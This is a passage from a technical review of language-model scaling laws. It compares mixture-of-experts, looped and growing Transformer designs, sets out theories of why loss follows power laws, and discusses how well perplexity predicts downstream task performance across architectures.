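Mixture-of-experts models also lose training time when they send tokens to experts on different chips, because the chips do no useful arithmetic in the meantime. Two designs with the same FLOPs can therefore need very different amounts of chip time. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) measured this effect at Amazon by fitting a scaling law to models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion stored parameters, then combining it with a model of how fast each design runs on a given cluster.

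Counting only FLOPs, they found the same pattern as Tian and colleagues. At a budget of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOPs, the predicted loss kept falling until 98.5% of the parameters were idle, the sparsest setting their data covered. But four machines with Nvidia B200 chips couldn't deliver that many FLOPs in five days to any design with more than 96% idle. When each design got only the compute the cluster could deliver to it, the best sparsity was inside the tested range, with a predicted loss 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest design's.

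On the 32-expert curve of Ludziejewski and colleagues, a gap of that size corresponds to about 1.5 times the compute, though the two studies used different data. Sarkar and colleagues also trained models with up to 250 billion stored parameters to check the rankings. The order of the designs by loss reversed when they compared them by hardware time instead of FLOPs. The sparsest designs, for which scaling laws based on FLOPs predict the largest multipliers, therefore have the advantage that depends most on the cluster.

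## Looped Transformers and models that grow during training

A looped Transformer uses the same parameters several times on each token, whereas a mixture of experts stores far more parameters than it uses on each token. The text goes once through an opening group of layers (the prelude), several times through a middle group (the core), and once through a closing group (the coda). If the groups have P, C and D layers and the model makes K passes through the core, it stores P + C + D layers but runs P + KC + D. For example, a model with eight stored layers, split 2, 3 and 3, runs 11 layers with two passes through the core and 17 with four.

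Looping saves memory but not compute, because a second pass through a layer takes as many operations as a new layer would. For a fixed amount of compute, looping helps only if reusing layers lowers the loss more than using the same operations for new layers, a wider model or more text.

Growing a model during training saves compute. A fixed-depth model runs all its layers from the start of training, although the simple patterns it mostly learns early on may not need them. A growing model starts shallow and gains depth partway through, either by making more passes through a shared core, which adds no parameters, or by copying the trained core and letting each copy learn its own weights.

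### Early looped models

*Universal Transformers* (2018) introduced a looped Transformer, which reused the same weights at every depth. The model could also learn when to stop, which worked better than a fixed number of passes. Kaplan and colleagues later found that such models performed slightly better than standard Transformers at equal parameter counts but slightly worse at equal compute. Google's study of ten architectures found the same pattern.

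### Growth and looping with separate tuning

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether looping or growing a Transformer could change the slope. They trained a standard Transformer and seven variants, at seven or eight sizes each, on FineWeb, a corpus of web text, with budgets of about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs.

The simplest variant adds one step to a standard Transformer. Each token has a running vector to which every layer adds its output. The vector grows with depth, so each later layer contributes a smaller share of it, and the deepest layers can end up changing very little. The extra step replaces the running vector h with

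Norm(h) + αe

where Norm rescales h to a standard size, e is the prelude's output and α is a constant. The model applies this normalise-and-inject step before each pass through the core and again before the coda, at almost no cost in compute.

The table gives compute multipliers over the standard Transformer. Three of the four values for shared weights come from dividing the published multipliers by the published ratios between designs.

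| Design | Passes through the core | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOPs | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper standard Transformer | – | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Normalise-and-inject step only | 1 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Looped, shared weights | 2 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Separate weights | 2 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Growing, shared weights | 2, then 4 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Growing, separate weights | 2, then 4 | 1.30 | 1.55 |

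All the designs below the first row have multipliers that rise with compute, so their exponents are better than the standard Transformer's. For growth with separate weights, the fitted exponent was 0.1168, about 5% higher than the standard Transformer's 0.1113. The rising multipliers are stronger evidence than the exponents, because Chen and colleagues obtained them by interpolating between measured runs, without relying on a fitted floor. The gains also held when they counted training time instead of FLOPs.

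In the table, giving each pass its own weights changes only the coefficient, since the lead over shared weights stays at 6% to 8% without growth and 14% to 16% with it. Growth does improve the slope, even in models without the normalise-and-inject step. Looping with a fixed number of passes adds essentially nothing beyond what that step achieves alone.

### Why tuning decides the result

Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately. They chose its basic settings at a small size, then its best ratio of tokens to parameters, when to grow the model (after 50–80% of training), and a rule for lowering the learning rate as models get larger.

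The architectures needed separate tuning because a 5% better exponent lowers the loss so little that an unsuitable training recipe can hide the improvement. With the standard Transformer's settings, the normalise-and-inject model's multiplier stayed flat instead of rising, which would have suggested a better coefficient but an unchanged exponent. The same settings raised the loss of the two-pass model with separate weights by 0.0133 nats.

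Poor tuning can also exaggerate a gain. The best learning rate scaled as parameter count to the power −0.8 for the standard Transformer and −0.5 or −0.6 for most variants. When Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate at every size, the standard Transformer was hurt most, which inflated the variants' multipliers.

Scaling also depends on the network's shape. The normalise-and-inject model lost its growing advantage when the researchers doubled its depth relative to its width. A two-pass looped model fell behind the standard Transformer at the largest budgets when they enlarged its core but kept the prelude and coda at a fixed depth. A better scaling exponent in this study therefore depends on the recipe as well as the design.

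### What is measured and what is projected

To check the growth curve beyond the fitted range, Chen and colleagues trained a model that grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters. Training used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, eight times the largest amount in the fits. The data came from FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of the same corpus, where smaller runs had shown a similar gap in exponents. The loss was 0.03 nats below the prediction, so the gains from compute had not started to fade.

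The researchers trained no standard Transformer at that budget, so their multiplier of 1.8 depends on extending the standard Transformer's curve from smaller runs. Their multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs, roughly the scale of a modern pretraining run, comes from extending both curves by five orders of magnitude. The standard error of each exponent is below 0.001, but if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the projection would range from about 2.2 to 3.2. That range doesn't account for any change in behaviour at large scale.

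The 7.4-billion-parameter model also scored 0.387 on CORE, a set of 22 language tasks on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The forecast was 0.384, and the 13-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scores an estimated 0.385 but used about 20 times as much compute. Most of that difference in compute isn't due to growth, because GPT-3 dates from 2020 and was trained on different data. Based on the fitted curves, a standard Transformer trained with the modern recipe would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the grown model to match the various GPT-3 models.

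Those ratios are larger than the multipliers for loss because the grown models gave more probability to correct answers than expected from their loss and the trend across the eight designs. The gains varied by task, and some of the largest were on matching brackets and several reading tests.

### Why added depth might change the slope

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that compute-optimal models get deeper as compute budgets rise, and that standard Transformers waste a growing share of the added depth. To measure the waste, they turned the running vector after each layer into a prediction and found the layer where that prediction came close to the model's final prediction. At 10^20 FLOPs, this happened at layer 20 in the deeper standard Transformer and at layer 24 in the model with the same layers plus the normalise-and-inject step.

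A more direct test supports this explanation. When the researchers kept every model at 11 layers and increased only the width, the step still helped, but its advantage no longer grew with compute. The evidence for growing models during training is less direct. The proposed explanation is that deeper models have a larger share of layers they can't use early in training. Growing a model too early or too late did raise the loss, as this predicts, but that doesn't show that the unused share increases with depth.

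Developers already grow large models during training. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a mixture of experts with 209 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active, that gained layers and experts in four steps during pretraining. In smaller tests, doubling the depth once saved about 20% of training compute. This result doesn't show whether growth improves the slope, because the researchers fitted the grown and ungrown models with the same exponent (0.0597), which forces the percentage saved to be the same at every scale. In the same paper, adding layers raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points at equal compute, while adding experts and using more of them per token raised it by 0.7.

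*UpLoop* (2026) combines growth with looping. It starts with a quarter of the final depth and copies the whole stack once. It then replaces the middle half with three copies of that half, which produces the prelude, core and coda of a looped model. The copied layers train independently afterwards.

### Why studies of looping disagree

Two studies from April 2026 reached opposite conclusions about looping because they controlled for different things. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the same number of stored parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, a looped model with eight passes had a perplexity of 11.42, compared with 11.95 for a Transformer trained on the same amount of text. But the looped model ran its middle third eight times, so it used more than three times as many layers per token as the Transformer.

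Prairie and colleagues also fixed the compute budget and varied how they split it between extra passes and extra text. The best number of passes for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 2 at 10^18 FLOPs to 10 at 6.4 × 10^19. But without looping, the larger budget is enough for more than 500 training tokens per parameter, far above the usual 20. A larger model would probably have used the compute better, but the experiment kept the model size fixed.

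Every model in the other study, *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026), ran 20 layers and used nearly the same compute per token. Models with more passes therefore had a smaller core and fewer parameters, about 61% of the unlooped model's with two passes and 31% with eight. At the best model size for each budget, the loss was 0.03 to 0.06 nats higher than the unlooped model's with two passes and 0.09 to 0.12 higher with eight. At about 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment, the four-pass model's loss was still 0.061 nats higher.

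In one setup, Chen and colleagues found that the best number of passes rose with compute, as in *Parcae*, when they fixed the stored size, but stayed between one and two at every budget when they let the size vary.

Chen and colleagues still disagree with Schwethelm and colleagues about two passes, which beat the standard Transformer in Chen and colleagues' results. The normalise-and-inject step before the coda probably explains much of the difference, since Schwethelm and colleagues' design injects the prelude's output only before each pass. In Chen and colleagues' runs at equal depth and width, the looped model had a loss of 3.270, compared with 3.277 for the standard Transformer. Without the injection before the coda, the looped model's loss rose to 3.291, again worse than the standard Transformer's.

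### How much a repeated layer is worth

Researchers express the value of looping as an effective parameter count, which is the size of the unlooped model that would reach the same loss on the same amount of text. If N_once counts the parameters that a model uses once per token and N_rec those in the core,

N_eff = N_once + g·N_rec

where g is the number of separate copies of the core that the repeated passes are worth. Prairie and colleagues set g equal to the number of passes. Schwethelm and colleagues fitted a power law, g = r^0.46 for r passes, with a confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53 for the exponent. By their estimate, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performs like an unlooped one with 580 million but takes as much training compute as one with 1 billion.

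*Truncate or Not?* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a different curve to 230 configurations from nearly 600 training runs. In its formula, g can't exceed about 3, however many passes the model makes. The table compares the two fits. The third column is for a version of Schwethelm and colleagues' model with hyperconnections, which carry several parallel running vectors from one pass to the next. Hyperconnections raised the exponent to 0.65.

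| Passes, and compute in copies of the core | Schwethelm and colleagues | Same, with hyperconnections | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.57 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 2.60 | 3.86 | 2.80 |

In every row, the passes use more compute than the equivalent parameters would, so both fits favour an unlooped model when its size is free to vary. Xiong and colleagues estimate a much higher value for a second pass, although they used the same basic design and training recipe. This is probably because their unlooped models had only 8 to 16 layers, so a second pass also made a shallow network deeper, whereas Schwethelm and colleagues ran 20 layers in every model.

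Two passes can still be a good choice when memory is scarce. Xiong and colleagues trained a looped model with 344 million parameters, not counting the embedding table, to a loss of 2.36 nats. The compute-optimal unlooped model needed 471 million parameters to reach 2.37. The looped model used 27% fewer parameters but 8% more compute.

A common way to save compute is truncation, which sends the error signal back through only the last few passes. Schwethelm and colleagues found that it reduced the loss but also their exponent, from 0.45 to 0.38, so each pass helped less and the gain came from training wider models on more text. Xiong and colleagues found that truncation helps when the number of passes is fixed in advance, but that otherwise it is better to make fewer passes and train all of them.

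### Looped mixtures of experts

Looping should be more useful in a mixture of experts, because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass. The token then meets new parameters even though the model reuses its weights. To measure this, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, trained models at Meta with 0.3 to 1 billion active parameters, up to 16 experts and up to eight passes. They fitted

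N_eff = N_act + κ₁(m)·N_loop·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂(m)))

N_act is the number of active parameters, N_loop the number in the core, R the number of passes and m the share of parameters that are active. The gain can't exceed κ₁(m)·N_loop. Both κ₁ and κ₂ increase as m falls, so a sparser model has a higher limit and takes more passes to approach it.

The evidence for a ceiling comes from using runs with at most eight passes to predict the loss of models with 16. For dense models, the typical error was 0.009 nats with the bounded formula, 0.031 with a power law and 0.257 when assuming that every pass is worth a full copy.

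Under the Meta researchers' law, the best amount of looping depends on how much memory the weights can take up. For a budget of 5 × 10^21 FLOPs, it gives two passes and eight experts if the weights must fit in 3 GB, but 16 experts and no looping if they can take up 10 GB. In a direct test at equal training compute, a looped model with 1.3 billion stored parameters and four passes roughly matched an unlooped one with 2.9 billion on two reasoning benchmarks (31.5 against 29.8 and 41.5 against 42.9). It did much worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge (27.1 against 39.8). Extra passes seem to help a model use what it has stored, but they don't give it more room to store facts.

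*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other organisations, found that looping helped even when the looped model closely matched the unlooped one in FLOPs per token, stored parameters and memory for keys and values. The looped model ran the middle half of its layers twice. In one pair, matching meant reducing the width from 1,280 to 1,056 and raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. Three or four passes did worse than two because the model had to be even narrower.

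The looped models saved 7% to 10% of training compute at 10^20 FLOPs and 15% to 18% at 10^21. Their fitted compute exponent was 0.250, against 0.237 for the unlooped models. However, each design had its own fitted floor, and the looped models' slightly higher floor makes their slope look steeper. The researchers estimate savings of about 20% to 24% at 10^22 FLOPs, but that is beyond the range of the data, and for two of the three sparsity levels the 95% interval starts at zero. Both designs used the same optimizer and schedule, and Chen and colleagues' tuning experiments suggest that tuning each separately could widen or narrow the gap.

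*SMELT* and the Meta study differ on whether looping helps when memory is plentiful. *SMELT* redesigned the looped model to use its budgets well, and its models were mostly sparser than Meta's. Under Meta's law, sparser models gain more from extra passes.

### Repeated data

All the comparisons so far used models trained on new text. Developers who run out of good text have to repeat it, and models then begin to overfit, memorising the training set and getting worse on other text. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, with the normalise-and-inject step in every model. At equal compute, the best number of passes through the core rose from about 1.4 at the smallest budget to 6.7 at the largest. At that largest budget, the looped models' loss was 0.11 nats lower than that of models with one pass through the core.

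The usual remedy for overfitting is weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. Chen and colleagues tuned it for every size of single-pass model, and the best of these still needed 2.2 times as much compute as a looped model of fixed size to reach the same loss. The best weight decay rose with the number of stored layers but barely changed with the number of passes. They take this as a sign that overfitting depends on how many parameters a model stores, not how many layers it runs. In a further test, models with separate weights for each pass did slightly better than looped ones at the two smallest budgets and worse at the three larger ones.

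The advantage depends on how often the text repeats. With 250 million tokens repeated four times, the best number of passes stayed near one to two, as with new text. The ten-pass experiment was also extreme because its models, with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, had more parameters than unique training tokens. Large language models usually train on many unique tokens per parameter, so they may never reach the point where looping becomes the better use of compute.

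## What might fix the slope of a scaling law

Most of the design changes compared so far moved the loss curve without clearly changing its steepness. The exceptions, such as replacing an LSTM with a Transformer or growing a model during training, are hard to judge without some idea of why loss follows a power law. Some theorists trace the exponent to the structure of the data, in which case changing the architecture should rarely affect it. Others trace it to mechanisms that nearly all current language models share, and a few have found conditions in which design or training changes it.

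### Exponents that come from the data

Images and texts are represented by thousands of numbers, but real examples vary in far fewer independent ways, and the number of those ways is the data's intrinsic dimension, d. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) uses d to explain how loss falls with model size, and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to the amount of data.

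If D training examples are spread over a d-dimensional surface, the typical distance from a new example to the nearest known one shrinks as D^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples. A network that approximates a smooth function with straight pieces has an error proportional to the square of the distance, and its loss is proportional to the square of the error. This gives

L ∝ D^(−4/d)

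The same exponent applies to parameters, which limit how many pieces the network can use.

Bahri and colleagues tested this on artificial data for which they could choose d, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. The match was less clear on real images. When they merged the 100 categories of one image set into fewer, broader ones, the exponent did not change, but adding noise to the images strongly affected it.

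For text, d is much harder to estimate. Under the 4/d rule, the re-estimated Chinchilla exponent for model size (0.348) implies that web text has about 11 dimensions, while the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found (0.076) implies about 53. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) estimates d from token embeddings and derives an exponent of 2/d for model size, which would halve the values of 11 and 53.

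Architecture can still matter in this theory, because the relevant dimension is that of the data as the trained network represents them. A molecule's orientation takes three angles to describe, so a network with built-in rotation symmetry has three fewer dimensions to learn. If the size and data exponents are both 4/d, the compute exponent is 2/d. The compute exponents that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured would then correspond to 14.1 dimensions for their unconstrained network and 11.6 for the rotation-symmetric EGNN, a difference close to three. But eSEN's exponent corresponds to about 5 dimensions, roughly nine fewer than the unconstrained network's, and rotation symmetry can account for only three of those.

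*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives the slope from how often each skill is useful, instead of from geometry. Suppose the k-th most common skill is useful for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(a+1)). A model that has learned the n most common skills then has a reducible loss proportional to the combined share of the skills it lacks, which scales as n^(−a). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N and the size exponent is a. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of relevant examples, n grows with dataset size D as D^(1/(a+1)) and the data exponent is a/(a+1). Merrill and colleagues used this theory to explain why Olmo Hybrid needs less data.

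As in Merrill and colleagues' account, a better architecture lowers a coefficient but doesn't change the exponents, because needing fewer parameters or examples per skill only multiplies n by a constant.

The predicted relation between the size and data exponents doesn't fit the best data well. Hoffmann and colleagues originally published exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. For a size exponent of 0.34, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and Michaud and colleagues noted that the published pair was slightly closer to their prediction than to equal exponents. But the re-estimated data exponent is 0.366, which is higher than the size exponent, and the theory requires it to be lower. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

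Michaud and colleagues also looked for individual skills in a small Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and grouped those whose losses responded similarly to changes in its parameters. Some groups were recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list. Group size fell with rank as a power law with exponent −1.24, compared with the −1.08 they expected from Pythia's scaling. They put the uncertainty in this exponent at 0.2 or more, which allows a scaling exponent a from 0.04 to 0.44, so the result is a very weak test of the theory.

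### Translation models with a shared exponent

Better evidence that an exponent can survive a change of architecture comes from Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*. Their main comparison of designs used English-to-German translation models of about 300 million parameters, trained on up to 512 million sentence pairs. One design was an ordinary encoder-decoder Transformer, one had only a decoder, and one combined a Transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder. They fitted

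L(D) = A·(1/D + K)^p

where K reflects the model's limited capacity. A single exponent, p = 0.285, fitted all three designs, with different values of A and K. As long as data is the bottleneck, the model with the LSTM decoder needs only (2.011/1.969)^(1/0.285), or 1.08, times as much data as the encoder-decoder Transformer.

Changing the data had a larger effect in one case. The exponent fell from about 0.28 to about 0.19 when a model produced the English sentences by translating the German ones back into English. Such a model makes systematic errors, and more data of the same kind doesn't average them out. Filtering out bad sentence pairs or adding random errors barely changed the exponent.

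These results fit the theories that trace exponents to data, but the architectures weren't very different. Even the LSTM design had a Transformer encoder, and Bansal and colleagues say they don't know whether the finding would hold for very different designs. Their exponent p also measures how loss falls with more data, not with more compute, so the result is compatible with the lower compute exponent that Gundlach and colleagues found for pure LSTMs.

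### The universality hypothesis

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents don't depend on power laws in the data at all. They propose that a large, well-trained language model has the loss

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where m is the model's width, ℓ its number of layers and L₀ the floor. Training time, τ, is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps.

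The first term comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the model assigns more probability to the right token, the training signal weakens and progress slows predictably. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) finds the one-third exponent in an intermediate stage of training, largely regardless of the data's details.

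The width term comes from superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. The squared overlap of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m. The depth term assumes that most layers make similar small corrections with independent errors. Averaging ℓ such corrections leaves a squared error proportional to 1/ℓ.

The compute exponent follows in three steps:

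1. A Transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so at a fixed size, making it 1% wider means making it about 2% shallower. The gain and the loss balance when c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ. Width and depth then grow in proportion, N grows as m³, and both terms fall as N^(−1/3).
2. If every step uses new text and the learning rate and batch size stay the same, τ is proportional to D. The training term becomes c_D/D^(1/3), and the formula is now the Chinchilla law with both exponents equal to one third.
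3. For a fixed compute of 6ND, the sum of the size and data terms is lowest when they are equal. N and D then each grow as C^(1/2), so the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

An exponent of 1/6, or 0.167, means that halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute, compared with 1,024 times at 0.10.

Liu and Gore tested the formula on existing runs from three groups of Transformers. For four Pythia models, they let the time exponent vary and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. Fitting the exponents freely to 235 reconstructed Chinchilla runs gave 0.87 ± 0.06 for width, 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth and 0.34 ± 0.01 for data. The same kind of fit to 324 runs from Farseer, a separate scaling study, gave 0.30 ± 0.01 for size and 0.349 ± 0.009 for data.

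The data exponents agree well with one third. The width and size exponents are a little low, by about two and three standard errors. Liu and Gore left out the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, because they expect the formula to hold only after enough training. Leaving these runs out is reasonable, but it means the fits can't show where the formula stops working.

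Liu and Gore expect mixtures of experts and looped Transformers to have different coefficients, especially c_ℓ, but the same exponents. An LSTM language model also ends in a softmax, so its time exponent should be one third too. If so, its low measured compute exponent might come partly from how the experiment scaled the model, because widening a single layer never shrinks the depth term. But all three groups of runs are ordinary dense Transformers, so they support the claim that exponents are similar across datasets and training recipes but don't directly test other architectures. The experiments on models that grow during training count against that claim, because the exponent rose by about 5%.

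### How design or training could change the slope

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), solved a simplified model in which the type of training can change the exponent. In lazy training, a network roughly keeps its random initial features and only learns how to combine them. In feature learning, it changes the features too. When the initial features already suit the task, both types of training give the same exponents. For harder tasks, feature learning can make the loss fall faster with both training time and compute.

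This compares training regimes, not architectures. But the architecture determines the initial features, so the same task could be hard for one design and easy for another. In *Implicit Bias Produces Neural Scaling Laws in Learning Curves*, D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025) found that convolutional networks and Vision Transformers trained to classify images followed scaling laws of the same form, but the exponents depended on details such as the training algorithm.

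Depth offers a more specific route. Chen and colleagues explained the growing advantage of their modified Transformers by arguing that standard ones waste an increasing share of their layers. Liu and Gore's formula can show how much this would matter. Suppose the depth term falls as ℓ^(−q) instead of 1/ℓ. Repeating the three steps gives a compute exponent of

γ = q/(5q + 1)

If wasted layers hold q at 0.77, γ is 0.159. A change that made all the layers useful and raised q to 1 would bring γ to 0.167. That 5% gain is about what Chen and colleagues measured for growth. The Chinchilla runs can't rule this out, because their estimate of q has a standard error of 0.20. Liu and Gore also describe a regime in which each layer takes a small step along a smooth path and q is 3. That would give a γ of 0.188, but they find that current models behave as if q were 1.

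### The spread among Transformers

Published compute exponents for ordinary Transformers vary widely. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each model size, and the table includes their results.

| Fit | Text | Compute range (FLOPs) | Floor (nats) | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
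| Gundlach and colleagues | C4 | 10^16 to 2 × 10^17 | 1.9 | 0.093 |
| Porian and colleagues | Two web corpora | 10^16 to 3 × 10^19 | 1.68–2.01 | 0.092–0.106 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | MassiveText | 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 | 1.69 | 0.154 |
| Same runs, re-estimated | MassiveText | 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 | 1.82 | 0.178 |

Even without the re-estimate, the highest exponent is 67% above the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues measured a Transformer exponent only 39% above their LSTM exponent. Comparisons within one study avoid most of this variation, but a new architecture's exponent from one study can't be compared with a Transformer exponent from another.

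Some of the spread comes from the floor. If the true floor is E and the researcher subtracts E′ instead, the fitted exponent near a loss L is roughly

γ_fit = γ·(L − E)/(L − E′)

Liu and Gore's fit to the Chinchilla runs has a loss floor of 1.76 and an exponent of 1/6, and gives a loss of 2.55 nats at 10^20 FLOPs. Near that point, assuming a floor of 1.5 would give an exponent of 0.126, and assuming 1.9 would give 0.202. With no floor, the exponent would be 0.052, close to the values Kaplan and colleagues and the xLSTM study found without subtracting a floor. Fitted floors that differ between designs, as in some of the hybrid studies, can therefore create or hide a difference in slope.

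The floor can't explain the low exponents of the smallest models, though. The losses in Gundlach and colleagues' runs are about 3 nats above the floor, so moving it by 0.3 nats changes the exponent by only about 10%. Raising their exponent from 0.093 to 1/6 would require a floor of about 3.2 nats, well above the total loss of many larger models.

The range of compute is a better explanation, since the exponents in the table rise with it. Liu and Gore suggest that small or briefly trained models are still in an early regime, in which their predictions are too spread out for the softmax effect to dominate. They cite a theory for that regime, based on the statistics of language, that predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. Combining this with a size exponent of one third gives a compute exponent of 0.099 to 0.121, close to what the studies of small Transformers report.

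Tuning also changes the fitted slope. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises) and choosing settings for each model size each lowered the loss of small runs by up to 0.5 nats but barely helped large ones. Only their fully tuned runs followed a curve that extrapolated well. If the smallest run is about 3 nats above the floor, an error of 0.5 nats there steepens the slope over their range of compute by about 0.02, compared with a gap of 0.026 between the LSTM and Transformer exponents.

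### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations by training at least two architectures on at least two kinds of text, such as web pages and code, and tuning each combination separately. The theories based on data predict that the exponent changes with the text and usually not with the architecture. Liu and Gore predict that neither matters once training has gone far enough. If the exponent depends on usable depth, the architecture matters, but its effect should disappear when the models grow only in width. Researchers would therefore have to vary width, depth and the number of tokens independently.

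The runs should cover at least 10^18 to 10^21 FLOPs to show whether the slope of a single well-tuned family steepens towards 1/6. Over that range, the reducible loss falls to 53% of its starting value if the exponent is 0.093 and to 32% if it is 0.167, which would be easy to tell apart. Detecting a 5% difference between two architectures would be much harder and would depend on careful tuning.

Researchers could remove the uncertainty about the floor by training on text sampled from an existing language model. The sampling model's probabilities are known for every token, so its average loss on its own text is the exact floor for any network that reads the same context. The slope on such text might differ from the slope on human writing, as it did for the back-translated sentences. But both architectures would learn from the same text with a known floor, so a misjudged floor could not explain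 a difference between their exponents.

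## How well perplexity predicts performance across architectures

Almost every comparison so far has ranked architectures by loss or perplexity, but these don't always predict how well a model does the tasks people use it for. In Google's study of ten architectures, two models with equal perplexity scored 19 points apart on SuperGLUE. Perplexity can still be a good guide if researchers measure it the same way for every model and know what it leaves out.

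### What makes two perplexities comparable

A model's perplexity depends on the text used to test it. In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained several Korean models of 1.3 billion parameters with the same tokenizer, each on a different kind of text. The model trained on blogs had a perplexity of 84 on news articles and 600 on comment threads. On a mixed sample, its perplexity was lower than that of the model trained on news (152 against 235), but on news alone it was higher (84 against 60). Models should therefore be compared on the same test text, and a ranking on one kind of text may not hold on another.

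Because loss is an average per token, researchers who compare models with different tokenizers convert it to bits per byte. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, give the formula as

bits per byte = (tokens × loss)/(bytes × ln 2)

Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and another cuts it into 200. A model using the first has a loss of 1.85 nats per token, and a model using the second has a loss of 2.20. The first model has the lower perplexity, 6.4 against 9.0, but the second predicts the passage better, with a loss of 0.635 bits per byte against 0.667.

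Context length also needs to match, because a model scored on 8,192-token segments has an advantage over one whose context resets every 1,024 tokens.

The remaining condition is an exact probability for each token. Most language models generate text from left to right, and multiplying the probabilities they give to successive tokens yields the exact probability of the whole text. A diffusion language model of the common masked kind starts from a row of blanks and fills them in, in no fixed order. Its probability for a text is an average over all possible orders, and a text of just 20 tokens has 2.4 × 10^18 of them. Researchers therefore average the loss over a sample of orders instead. If σ is an order and p(x|σ) is the probability of the text x when the model fills it in that way, then

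−log(average of p(x|σ)) ≤ average of −log p(x|σ)

Researchers can estimate an upper bound on a diffusion model's true loss, so the model's reported perplexity is also an upper bound. If this bound is lower than a Transformer's exact perplexity, the diffusion model predicts the text better. If it is higher, the comparison is inconclusive.

### Perplexity as a measure of capacity

Within one architecture family, perplexity follows model size closely, but only if researchers tune every model well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers of 4 to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen training settings. When they tried 4 or 16 settings per size, the best losses didn't follow a scaling law. With 64 settings the losses clearly followed one, and with 256 they followed it accurately. Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, about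 8% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. A small model's perplexity may therefore depend as much on its tuning as on its capacity.

Parameter count predicts loss less reliably across architecture families than within one. Compute-optimal xLSTMs and Transformers with the same number of parameters had nearly the same loss, but in Google's study, an MLP-Mixer needed almost four times as many parameters as a Transformer to reach the same perplexity. To reach a given loss, a mixture of experts needs more stored parameters than a dense model, and a looped model needs fewer.

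### Correlations among Transformer variants

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues at Google (2021) ran an early test of whether lower perplexity leads to better task scores. They pretrained about 50 variants of a 223-million-parameter Transformer to fill in missing stretches of text, the same objective as in the later study of ten architectures. They then fine-tuned the models on SuperGLUE, XSum (writing short summaries of articles) and WebQuestions (answering factual questions from memory).

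Spearman's rank correlation between perplexity and task performance was 0.87 for SuperGLUE, 0.80 for XSum and 0.69 for WebQuestions. This measure is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers suggested that tasks requiring factual knowledge may benefit less from better perplexity.

Much of the SuperGLUE correlation comes from the variants that did badly on both measures. In this experiment, perplexity distinguished bad designs from good ones but was a poor guide to ranking the good ones. Among the 23 models with a loss below 1.85 nats, the rank correlation calculated from the published results is only about 0.5. Twelve of them, including the unmodified Transformer (1.838 nats), had losses within 0.01 nats of that figure, yet their SuperGLUE scores ranged from 71.7 to 76.5. That range is nearly as wide as the gap between the unmodified Transformer and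 the best-scoring variant in the study.

Some individual mismatches were much larger. The last column of the table gives scores for English-to-German translation by models that skipped pretraining.

| Design | Loss | SuperGLUE | XSum | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Transformer | 1.838 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 26.6 |
| ReZero with RMS normalisation | 1.875 | 70.3 | 17.3 | 26.2 |
| Transparent attention | 1.874 | 54.3 | 10.4 | 26.8 |
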